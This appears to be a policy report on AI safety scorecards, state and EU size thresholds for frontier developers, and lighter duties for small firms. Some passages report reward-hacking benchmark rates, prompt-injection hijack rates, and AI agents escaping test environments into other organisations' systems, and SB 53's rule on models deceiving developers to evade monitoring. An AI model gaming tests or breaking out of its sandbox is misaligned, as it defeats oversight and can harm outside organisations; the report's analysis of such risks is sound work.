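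Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU Code, yet it came last in the AI Safety Index and lost 37 points in the Transparency Index within a year. Meta refused to sign the Code, and its transparency score halved between 2024 and 2025. However, the Future of Life Institute's panel moved it up from sixth place to fourth between the last two editions of the AI Safety Index, partly because of a more detailed safety framework.

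### Disclosure and conduct

Critics can argue that all these scorings mostly reward good writing. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often cannot distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It does not score how well companies protect their model weights, because little about this is public. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the grades do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

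The index itself shows that companies' documents and results can differ. Its current harms domain covers measured behaviour on safety tests and known incidents. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, got an F for risk assessment but a C- for current harms. Meta got a higher grade than Z.ai for risk assessment, a D+, but a lower one for current harms, a D-, partly because of cases involving children. Similar gaps appear within a single domain. The panel considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it.

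Outsiders can also test the models directly. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the start-up Gray Swan has begun publishing results on 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8 per cent of cases and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, compared with 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

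Most of these results fit the order in the AI Safety Index, but Google's does not, since the index places it far above xAI. Google had the best results on another benchmark, which measures how often hidden instructions in a text can hijack a model. Attackers succeeded against its Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attempts. A single grade for Google would hide both results. Benchmarks are also limited, because they test a model and not the company behind it.

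A good record on paper and in tests does not rule out serious failures. OpenAI and Anthropic scored highest on the White House commitments and in the AI Safety Index, but they are also the companies whose agents broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Evidence collection for the index ended a month before OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face. Deducting points for each known incident would be a poor remedy because it would penalise companies that look for incidents, as Anthropic did when it found its cases by reviewing its own tests.

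The best argument for scoring disclosure is that it can lead companies to disclose more. For the 2024 edition of the Transparency Index, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. On average, each company disclosed new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators. This is a large effect for a project without legal powers, though the lower scores in 2025 suggest that it may not last. Companies that prepared their own reports in 2025 also scored considerably higher than those whose information the researchers had to find themselves. That difference may reflect effort more than openness, though the index is meant to encourage such effort.

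A company can also improve its score for keeping promises by promising less. The Future of Life Institute's panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as the voluntary system eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement. A grader who only checked whether companies kept their current promises would miss the change. SaferAI partly avoids this problem by grading the content of the promises, and its researchers also compared older and newer versions of some frameworks.

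### How much the weights matter

A company's total score depends on how much each item counts, and nobody has shown that a bug bounty matters as much as an insider threat programme. The White House study gives each of its 30 questions the same weight, so public reporting (seven questions) counts three and a half times as much as rewarding reports of flaws (two questions). Weighting the eight promises equally instead lowers the average from 53 to 49 per cent and moves Microsoft ahead of Google, by 74 per cent to 72.

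The ranking at the top of the table also depends on which promises are counted. OpenAI leads Anthropic by 25 points to 24, but OpenAI got two of three possible points, and Anthropic none, for promising to use AI on society's greatest challenges, which has little to do with safety. Without that promise, Anthropic leads by 24 to 23, and a one-point gap is weak evidence that either company does better.

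Some rankings, however, stay the same under almost any choice of weights. In the Transparency Index, Anthropic discloses nearly everything that OpenAI does and more. OpenAI is ahead on only two indicators, its bounty for AI flaws and its policy on storing and deleting data, so their order would reverse only if those two outweighed everything that only Anthropic discloses. Anthropic also leads every domain of the AI Safety Index except risk assessment, so it stays first unless that one domain out of six gets nearly all the weight. By contrast, even a small change in the weights would close the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which score 0.88 and 0.87.

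Graders can let readers check their scores by publishing how they reached them. The researchers who scored companies on the White House commitments released all 480 scores with reasons and sources, and the SaferAI team did the same for its 780, so readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C reflects agreement among seven experts or a split between Bs and Ds.

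A few of the institute's indicators also reward agreement with the graders. Of the ten indicators for information sharing, one gives companies credit for returning the institute's survey and another for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reasonably decline to endorse that statement while being very open about its models.

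### Whether large companies win on paperwork

A company with a policy department can publish a framework, a bug bounty page and a report on every model, while a firm with thirty employees may take sensible precautions without writing them down. The White House scores are consistent with this. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, all large or very well funded, averaged 74.4 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7 per cent. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 per cent, against 44.6 per cent for the eight that followed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so the researchers doubt that time explains the difference. They suspect that the commitments suited the first group better. The government had designed them for companies that develop the most advanced models.

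But the Forum's members finished in the middle of the Transparency Index. The top three were IBM, which is very large, and two much smaller companies, Writer and AI21 Labs. AI21 Labs raised its score from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025. All three sell mainly to businesses, whose lawyers and security teams ask suppliers for documentation. Wan and colleagues found such companies far more transparent than those that serve consumers, so the type of customer seems to affect transparency at least as much as company size does.

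In the German study, models from large commercial companies scored only slightly higher on average than those from smaller providers, at 27.6 points out of 42 against 25.3. Scores varied much more among the smaller providers, which had both the lowest, 18, and the highest, 38. The highest went to Apertus 70B, which the Swiss AI initiative designed with the AI Act in mind, so a small team can write excellent documentation if it plans for this from the start.

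Some of the smaller providers with low scores had adapted another company's model instead of training one from scratch, and they typically documented only their own changes. Dalerci and colleagues gave them few points for training data and computing power because their documentation did not repeat what the original developer had disclosed. Such a firm may be unable to describe data it never saw, even with more staff.

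## How a developer's size is measured: staff, revenue and computing power

Article 56 of the AI Act does not specify how to measure the "size and capacity" of the companies that take part in a code. Lawmakers have measured developers by staff (together with a financial limit), by revenue, and by the computing power used to train a model. These measures can classify the same company differently. For example, a firm with $300 million in revenue can be large under EU rules but not under Californian ones.

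### Staff and turnover in EU law

The EU's standard definition of an SME dates from 2003. According to the Council of the European Union (2025), an SME has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet total of up to €43 million. The balance sheet total is roughly the value of everything the company owns, including its cash. A company needs to meet only one of the two financial limits, so it can have large cash reserves and still be an SME if its turnover is low.

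In May 2025 the European Commission added a category, small mid-caps, for companies that have just outgrown the SME limits. *Definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025) requires fewer than 750 staff and either up to €150 million in turnover or up to €129 million in total assets, three times the SME figures. The July 2026 amendment added both definitions to the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council say that small mid-caps tend to grow faster and innovate more than SMEs but have similar trouble with administrative burdens.

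Other EU laws will soon use a higher ceiling for small mid-caps. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026), a package that simplifies several laws, raises it to fewer than 1,000 staff and either €200 million in turnover or €172 million in assets. Parliament adopted the package in November, but the Council still has to do so, according to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026). A company with 900 staff and a turnover of €180 million would then be a small mid-cap under data protection law but a large company under the AI Act. An earlier note by the Council of the European Union (2025) mentions requests from some governments for a turnover limit of €450 million.

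The definitions also take account of who owns a company. If another company holds most of the votes in a developer or otherwise controls it, the developer has to add all of that company's staff and turnover to its own. If the other company owns between 25 and 50 per cent of the developer, the developer adds the same percentage of that company's staff and turnover. This stops a large group from putting its AI work into a small subsidiary and claiming relief for it. Venture capital funds are an exception and can normally hold up to half of a company without affecting its size.

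A company loses its SME status only after exceeding the limits two years in a row, so a single year above them does not immediately bring new duties.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, measures developers by both computing power and revenue. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its controlling owner. Revenue from any source counts, not just revenue from AI.

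SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with catastrophic risks. It defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

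| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one, review it every year, and publish any material change with reasons within 30 days |
| Report on each new model, by its release | Website, contact channel, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework |
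| Risks from the company's own use of its models | No duty | Send the state a summary of any assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Same duty |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Nor about following the framework |
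| Whistleblowers | Do not silence or punish staff who work on these risks, and tell them their rights | Also run an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The last row weakens most of the duties in the middle column, because only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalty, and only from a large frontier developer. If a smaller frontier developer releases a model without a report, SB 53 sets no fine, though other Californian laws might apply. SB 53's whistleblower rules are stronger because employees of any frontier developer can sue under them.

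Unauthorised access to model weights or loss of control of a model is a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring is reportable even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The escape of OpenAI's agent in July would therefore probably not have been reportable unless the agent had deceived the company in this way.

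California's legislature found that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state might then need another law. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether a company can tell early on that the law covers it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The previous year's revenue is a simple test that a company can apply early, but outsiders cannot easily check a private company's revenue. A developer knows its planned computing power before training starts, but outsiders can usually only estimate it.

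### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature originally chose a different test for the RAISE Act, which was to apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and at a computing cost of over $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

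New York's RAISE Act, as amended, has the same thresholds as California's SB 53: 10^26 operations for a frontier developer, and more than $500 million in annual revenue for a large one. It covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so a Californian company with users there has to comply with both laws. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

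New York can also fine large developers more than California can for repeat violations. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original level. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is three times California's maximum per violation.

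The Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will write detailed rules and enforce parts of the act through a new office, and the state's Attorney General can enforce other parts. According to Davis Polk, the office can accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's own, as California's Office of Emergency Services can under SB 53. The department's rulemaking power could matter more than the difference in fines, because the department could specify what a framework must contain, which SB 53 largely leaves to the company.

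### Federal attempts to override state laws

Neither law has been overridden, though the technology industry and the Trump administration have sought a single national standard. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. A year later, the main attempts to override the laws were still an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). None of these is a statute, and EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state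 law alone.

Congress could override state AI laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on these developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The word "new" might protect laws that states have already passed, but a court would probably have to decide.

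On 19 November Trahan proposed making the bill a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive. It isn't obvious how this would apply to thresholds. A state that lowered its compute threshold to 10^25 would cover more companies than the federal law, but if it imposed lighter duties on them, people could argue about whether its law was more protective.

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), which makes a federal law that only removes state rules less likely. California's thresholds have spread. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group ARI counts three states with laws requiring safety frameworks. A Utah bill with the same two thresholds passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband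 Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

### Four developers under two sets of rules

The table classifies four imagined developers. New York's thresholds give the same results as California's.

| Developer | Size | Largest training run | EU | California |
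|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 40 staff, €2 million turnover | 2×10^25 | SME, model presumed to have systemic risk | Not covered |
| Mid-sized firm | 600 staff, $300 million revenue, €1 billion in assets | 3×10^26 | Large company, model presumed to have systemic risk | Frontier developer, but not a large one |
| Subsidiary | 60 staff; a group with 5,000 staff and $2 billion revenue owns 80% | 1.5×10^26 | Large company, model presumed to have systemic risk | Large frontier developer |
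| Retailer | 50,000 staff, $20 billion revenue | 5×10^24 | Large company, no presumption of systemic risk | Not covered |

The start-up has all the duties that come with a model with systemic risk, and its small size does not change that classification. The Code makes some of the duties lighter for SMEs. In California the start-up has no duties.

A company this small could plausibly afford the training run if it were well funded. If a rented chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour, the run would take about 14 million chip-hours and cost about $28 million. Salaries and failed experiments would add to the cost, but the work would not require hundreds of employees.

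The mid-sized firm used fifteen times as much computing power as the start-up. Its 600 staff would fit the EU's definition of a small mid-cap, but its turnover and assets are too high, so the EU treats it as a large company. The EU also treats its model as potentially dangerous. California's requirements are lighter because the firm's revenue is $200 million below the state's threshold. It has to publish only the basic facts about its model and does not need a safety framework.

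Ownership rules can determine whether a developer that is a subsidiary counts as large. If the group sold most of its shares in the developer and kept 30 per cent, EU rules would still add 30 per cent of the group's staff to the developer's own, for a total of 1,560, and the developer would remain a large company. Under SB 53, the group's $2 billion in revenue would count only if the 30 per cent stake gave it control. Without control, the developer would no longer count as large, even with the same staff and model.

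### Where staff and revenue mislead

Rules that use revenue to measure size can treat a well-funded developer as small, because a developer can spend years on research before selling anything. Suppose the start-up raises $1 billion from several venture capital funds, none of which controls it, and trains its next model with 2×10^26 operations. It would still be an SME in the EU because its turnover is tiny, and it would not be a large frontier developer in California because investment does not count as revenue.

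Revenue is also a delayed measure of size. A company that passes $500 million in 2027 does not become a large frontier developer until January 2028, and it might release several powerful models in between. A developer that gives its models away may never reach the threshold, however many people use them.

Staff numbers are an even weaker guide. A developer can hire contractors to label data or run its computers, and a team of forty can rent as many chips as it can pay for. Headcount gives some indication of who is available to write reports, so it is more useful for setting a report's length than for deciding whether a model needs one.

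### Where computing power misleads

*Regulating the AI Frontier*, an older paper from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, argued that a high training-compute threshold would automatically exempt smaller developers, because the largest models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

That exemption shrinks as computing gets cheaper. At the prices in the example, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million. If the price halves, it costs about $69 million, and smaller companies start to cross the threshold. New York's original $100 million test would have kept them exempt, but it would also have excluded models that cost less only because their developers had found cheaper chips.

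Better training methods can instead bring capable models below a threshold. If the start-up could reproduce its model with 8×10^24 operations, the new version would be just as capable but no longer presumed to have systemic risk. The Commission could still designate it as having systemic risk. SB 53 gives no equivalent power, so the state would have to change the law.

Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, use OpenAI's o1 as an example. Released in 2024, it worked through problems before answering and did better the more computing power it used while thinking. That computing power does not count toward the training total. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at coding, although it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26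 operations to train. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that regulators could once roughly predict a model's abilities from the size of its training run, and could see who was planning a large run by tracking chips and energy.

Even the training total is open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, repeat a crashed run, or try a technique that did not work. Suppose a model's main run takes 9×10^25 operations and the artificial data another 2×10^25. The model is above California's threshold only if the data counts. States with identical thresholds could count compute differently, and developers have a reason to prefer the lower total.

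Modified models are even harder to classify. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9×10^25 operations, and another improves it with 2×10^25 more. SB 53 counts both the original training and later modifications, so the resulting model, at 1.1×10^26 operations, is a frontier model. But a frontier developer must itself have used enough computing power to reach the threshold. Neither company appears to have done so, which means the model could have no frontier developer under the law.

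The EU would at least cover the first company, since its original model is far above 10^25. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computing power. A third here is 3×10^25, so the second company would have no provider duties for its change, even if the change had made the model much better at hacking.

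### Staying just below a limit

Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay below it. The best-known evidence comes from France, where firms with 50 or more employees must follow many additional labour laws, including duties to set up a works council and a health and safety committee. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found an unusually large number just below 50 employees. They estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour, and that the overall loss was 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 0.9 per cent if wages could fall freely to offset some of the cost of hiring.

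These figures don't carry over to AI reporting, because the French rules affected hiring decisions across a whole economy, while only a few companies train the largest models. Much of the cost of a report is also the same whether a developer has 60 employees or 600. But the French study shows that even a moderate burden can change what size firms choose to be.

Companies are most likely to stay below a threshold when they give up little by doing so. A firm that stops hiring at 49 employees gives up growth, and a developer that turned away customers to keep its revenue below $500 million would lose far more than it saved on paperwork. Cutting a training run from 1.02×10^26 operations to 9.9×10^25, however, would probably make almost no difference to the model. The compute threshold is therefore the easiest to avoid, although companies at the frontier are unlikely to limit their training runs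 for long if their competitors don't.

Lawmakers can reduce this incentive by increasing duties gradually. The EU's small mid-cap category does this by adding a step between SMEs and large companies. But it also gives companies a second limit to stay below, and the *Omnibus IV* text warns of a "cliff-effect" when companies outgrow the relief.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to avoid many of these problems by regulating large developers as companies. Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development for advanced, general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and suggest lawmakers could instead use spending on computing power alone, or a combination of the two.

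Some writers compare AI developers to banks. It makes sense to regulate each drug because a drug changes little after approval. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank manages them badly, so regulators supervise the bank itself. An AI model likewise faces new attacks after its release, and its safety depends on the developer's monitoring and security.

Some dangers come from the developer as a whole rather than from any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal safeguard. It might also run hundreds of small models together as one system, each far below any compute threshold. Rules that apply only to large models would not cover these cases, but a supervisor of the whole company could ask about them.

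Ball and Ramakrishnan also reject regulating models once they show dangerous abilities, because a developer could then avoid the rules by not testing for those abilities. A spending trigger does not give developers that reason to skip tests. It would also probably need fewer updates, since the list of companies that spend billions on AI changes more slowly than the technology.

The main objection is that the trigger would not cover a small company that builds a dangerous model until its spending grew. In the example, the start-up's training run costs $28 million, far below the $1 billion trigger. Even the mid-sized firm, whose run would cost about $417 million, could stay below it. The retailer would be covered if it spent $1.5 billion a year on AI research, although its best model is the weakest of the four. Ball and Ramakrishnan see the exemption for smaller companies as an advantage, because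 regulators have little time and expertise to spare. Their view is reasonable while the biggest spenders build the most dangerous models. If AI automates much of AI research, as they expect developers to attempt, companies may be able to do much more with a small budget.

Spending is also hard to define. Somebody has to decide whether the total includes a new data centre, free computing time from an investor, or research that serves both a chatbot and a search engine. The sample definition depends partly on whether the company had the "express or foreseeable aim" of building a model with human-like abilities, which is open to dispute. Few private companies publish their research budgets, so outsiders could not easily check which companies are covered.

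Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep some rules for models. They mention that a model could trigger duties that apply to the whole company, which is close to what California and New York have done. Training one model with more than 10^26 operations brings a company under California's SB 53, but a large developer's framework must also cover its security, internal governance and internal use of its models.

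Adding a spending test to the revenue test would also improve the measure, because a developer with $1 billion in investment and no sales would then count as large. Both numbers would come from the company's accounts, which auditors often check already. The compute threshold would still decide which developers the law covers and would still need regular updates.

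## How duties are made lighter for smaller developers

Drafters can exempt companies that count as small from a duty or give them an easier version of it. They can also accept shorter or less frequent reports, simplify the forms, allow more time, let companies share the work, offer official help or lower the fines. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has the clearest examples, and the law that amended the AI Act in July 2026 has several more.

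### Why reports cost small companies more

Much of the cost of a report is the same for a company of any size, because every company has to read the rules, plan the tests, write the document and answer the regulator's questions. If, to use invented figures, this fixed part costs €600,000 a year and the rest costs 0.1 per cent of revenue, a company with an annual revenue of R euros spends a share of 600,000/R + 0.001 of its revenue on reporting.

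| Company | Revenue | Cost of reporting | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | €2 million | €602,000 | 30.1% |
| Small mid-cap | €100 million | €700,000 | 0.7% |
| Large company | €20 billion | €20.6 million | 0.1% |

The large company pays 34 times as much as the start-up, but the start-up pays a share of its revenue almost 300 times as large. Halving the fixed part of the cost would save the start-up 15 per cent of its revenue and make little difference to the large company.

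However, measuring the cost of reporting against revenue exaggerates the burden on a developer funded by investment. At the prices used earlier, a training run of 2×10^25 operations costs about $28 million, so a €600,000 report would add 2 or 3 per cent. A company that can raise money for the run can probably raise it for the report. The fixed-cost argument is stronger for a small firm that trains a modest model or adapts another developer's.

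*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates that employers spent an average of 1.34 per cent of their wage bills on compliance work between 2002 and 2014. The share peaked at workplaces with around 500 employees. Perhaps very small firms escape many rules, while mid-sized ones face most of them without a large corporation's economies of scale. The peak supports relief for small mid-caps as well as SMEs, but the study covers labour costs for regulation of every kind, so it cannot show what an AI safety report costs.

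Small companies can also lose customers to larger ones. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 websites as the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites were using 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for visitors from the EU. They tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so the market became 17 per cent more concentrated. The overall effect faded by the end of the year, though it lasted among advertising suppliers.

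In its November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act, the European Commission wrote that compliance weighs disproportionately on SMEs and small mid-caps. It estimated that the changes could save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million, but did not break this down by company size. It did no impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. It relied mainly on its own analysis, but also consulted small companies, and 106 SMEs replied in writing.

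### Exemptions and zero targets

Seven of the second draft's sixteen copyright indicators did not apply to SMEs. In most of these cases, SMEs still made the commitment but did not have to document compliance. For instance, an SME still committed to keep its web crawlers away from piracy websites, but it did not have to document which sites it excluded (KPI 2.5.1). It also did not have to document its steps against overfitting or the standards meetings it attended.

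These exemptions save very different amounts of work. A crawler that avoids piracy websites already needs a list of them, so saving a copy takes almost no effort. Without that copy, the AI Office cannot check whether the company kept its promise to avoid those sites. Recording how the company assessed each dataset it acquired (KPI 2.3.2) could take weeks, so that exemption is easier to justify.

One exemption also removed a commitment. Larger companies committed to let rightsholders lodge complaints, while SMEs only had to name a contact person. An author who believed a small company had trained on her novel could write to that person, but the company had not promised any procedure for handling her letter.

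Four of the 49 indicators for models with systemic risk had a target of zero for SMEs:

- 25 per cent of a larger company's evaluations should be fully portable, meaning that other researchers can easily run them.
- 10 per cent of its research hours should go to exploratory safety research.
- It should share guidance on collecting evidence with ten relevant parties.
- It should share three new evaluation tools, each with at least five other developers or evaluators.

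Apart from exploratory research, these targets mostly benefit other companies, so an SME that skipped them would still test its own model just as much. The targets for elicitation, state-of-the-art evaluations and the protection of model weights are the same for developers of every size.

If SMEs have a zero target, a company faces a sudden increase when it outgrows the SME limits. For a company with 100 researchers, each working 1,600 hours a year, the target for exploratory safety research would rise from zero to 16,000 hours, or ten full-time researchers. A target of 5 per cent of research hours for small mid-caps would split this increase into two steps of five researchers.

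### Lighter versions of the same duty

Under KPI 14.1, a larger company had to appoint a chief risk officer, or an equivalent, with a well-staffed risk function. An SME only had to make one executive responsible for managing risk and give that person enough staff, time and support. Under KPI 14.2, the board members who oversaw risk in a larger company would have an internal audit team reporting directly to them. In an SME, some board members had to oversee risk and have the resources to do so.

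This is sensible, because a company with forty employees cannot staff a risk department and an audit team. But the arrangement loses independence, since the executive responsible for risk might also lead the model's training, and KPI 14.1 did not prevent this. The drafters mentioned an external audit report as one way to inform the board, and for a small company, buying one would probably be cheaper than hiring auditors.

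The whistleblowing commitment used a threshold of 50 employees instead of the SME definition. Companies above it promised confidential reporting channels, an acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months. The commitment only encouraged smaller companies to adopt these protections, and in particular to tell staff every year about any AI Office mailbox for reports and to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. The two groups were companies with "more than 50" and "less than 50" employees, so a company with exactly 50 belonged to neither.

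The fixed-cost argument justifies only part of this relief. A confidential channel costs money to run, and it may not work in a company of thirty people, because colleagues can often guess who wrote a report. But a promise not to dismiss staff for raising concerns costs a company of any size very little, so the drafters could have kept that promise for all developers and relied on the mailbox in place of the channel.

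The July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, also uses lighter versions of duties, but for high-risk AI systems, which are products used in sensitive areas such as recruitment or medical devices. Their providers must run a quality management system, a set of written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping. Before the amendment, only companies with fewer than ten staff could use a simplified version of parts of this system. The European Parliament and Council extended this option to all SMEs without partner or linked companies. The Commission had also planned guidelines on simplified quality management for small mid-caps, but the adopted article leaves them out.

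### Shorter reports, simpler forms and later deadlines

In the second draft, Measure 5.1 required a Model Report to be as detailed as the model's highest risk tier warranted. A company of any size could justify a shorter report by arguing that its model was well behind the state of the art and very similar to models already on the EU market.

The drafters did not reduce the frequency of any report for SMEs. KPI 15.1, for example, called for companies of any size to review the Framework every six months. The disinformation code does vary reporting frequency by size, but a yearly report covers twice as many months as a half-yearly one, so reporting yearly does not necessarily halve the work.

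The Omnibus lightens duties for smaller developers mainly through simpler forms. SMEs and small mid-caps may submit simplified technical documentation for a high-risk system on a form that the Commission must create. Companies that choose this option must use the form, because their documentation would be hard to compare if each simplified it in its own way. The bodies that certify high-risk systems must accept the form. If they could reject it, cautious companies would prepare the full documentation anyway.

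The general-purpose Code also has a Model Documentation Form, which the European Commission describes as user-friendly. Any provider can use it. It probably helps small companies most, because they are less likely to have a documentation team, but they still have to fill in the same fields as larger ones.

The Omnibus also postpones the main duties for high-risk systems, for companies of every size. The duties for uses such as recruitment now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Parliament and the Council gave the lack of standards and guidance as a reason. A general delay can help small companies more, because they may have to wait for guidance where a large company can pay lawyers to work out what a vague rule requires.

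The Omnibus does not amend Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, which contain the duties of model providers, so an SME with a general-purpose model gets neither the simplified documentation form nor the later dates for that model. ACT, a trade association for small app companies, welcomes the changes to rules that its members found disproportionate but still sees gaps (*What European Startups and SMEs Should Know as the AI Omnibus*, 2026). Most app companies build on other firms' models, so the relief helps them more than it helps model developers.

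### Shared tests, official help and lower fines

The second draft encouraged companies to "share the load" of risk assessment by exchanging evaluations, good practice and infrastructure. Under Measure 10.8, experienced companies would aim to share their expertise with SMEs and newer developers. An industry body that organised the exchange could not use strict membership rules to exclude competitors.

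Suppose a test of hacking ability costs €900,000 to build and €50,000 to run on one model. Three small companies that each build their own test spend €950,000 apiece. If they build one together and split the cost equally, each spends €350,000. The saving comes entirely from sharing the fixed cost of building the test, and fixed costs are why reports are expensive for small companies.

Sharing tests has its own risks. If the three companies use the same flawed test, all three will miss the same danger. The test questions may also leak into training data, and a model that has seen the answers will look more capable than it is. The drafters warned that some test data could help somebody train a model for misuse. Sharing the software that runs a test is safer than sharing its questions.

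Help from the regulator can also cut costs. The Omnibus lets the AI Office set up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment where companies test new AI systems under an agreed plan before release. SMEs and small mid-caps would get priority. The sandbox would cover systems the AI Office supervises, including those a company builds on its own model, but not the model itself. The Commission's proposal mentioned 2028 as the starting date, while the adopted text only states that the Office "may" establish a sandbox. The proposal also estimated that the sandbox and the Office's new supervisory work would need 53 full-time posts, 15 of which existing staff could fill.

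The last technique is to lower the maximum fines. For breaches of most duties on AI systems, a large company faces a maximum of €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For an SME, the Act uses whichever is lower, and the Omnibus extends this to small mid-caps, except for fines on banned practices. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million therefore faces at most €3 million instead of €15 million.

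The lower cap does not cover a company's duties as a model provider, where the higher figure applies regardless of size. The start-up with a turnover of €2 million could pay up to €60,000 for most breaches involving its chatbot, and up to €15 million for a breach involving the model behind it. The AI Office could impose both fines, because the Omnibus puts it in charge of systems that companies build on their own models. The Commission must keep any fine proportionate, so an actual fine would probably be far below €15 million. But the gap between the two maximums is odd if small companies need protection from ruinous penalties.

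### What remains in the final Code

When the drafters dropped the indicators, they also dropped most of the variants for SMEs. The table compares the second draft with the final Code of July 2025.

| Second draft | Final Code |
|---|---|
| Seven copyright indicators do not apply to SMEs | No copyright indicators for anybody |
| Zero targets for SMEs on exploratory research, sharing and portable tests | No such targets for anybody |
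| An SME names one responsible executive, and a larger company has a chief risk officer with staff | Every signatory allocates the same four responsibilities |
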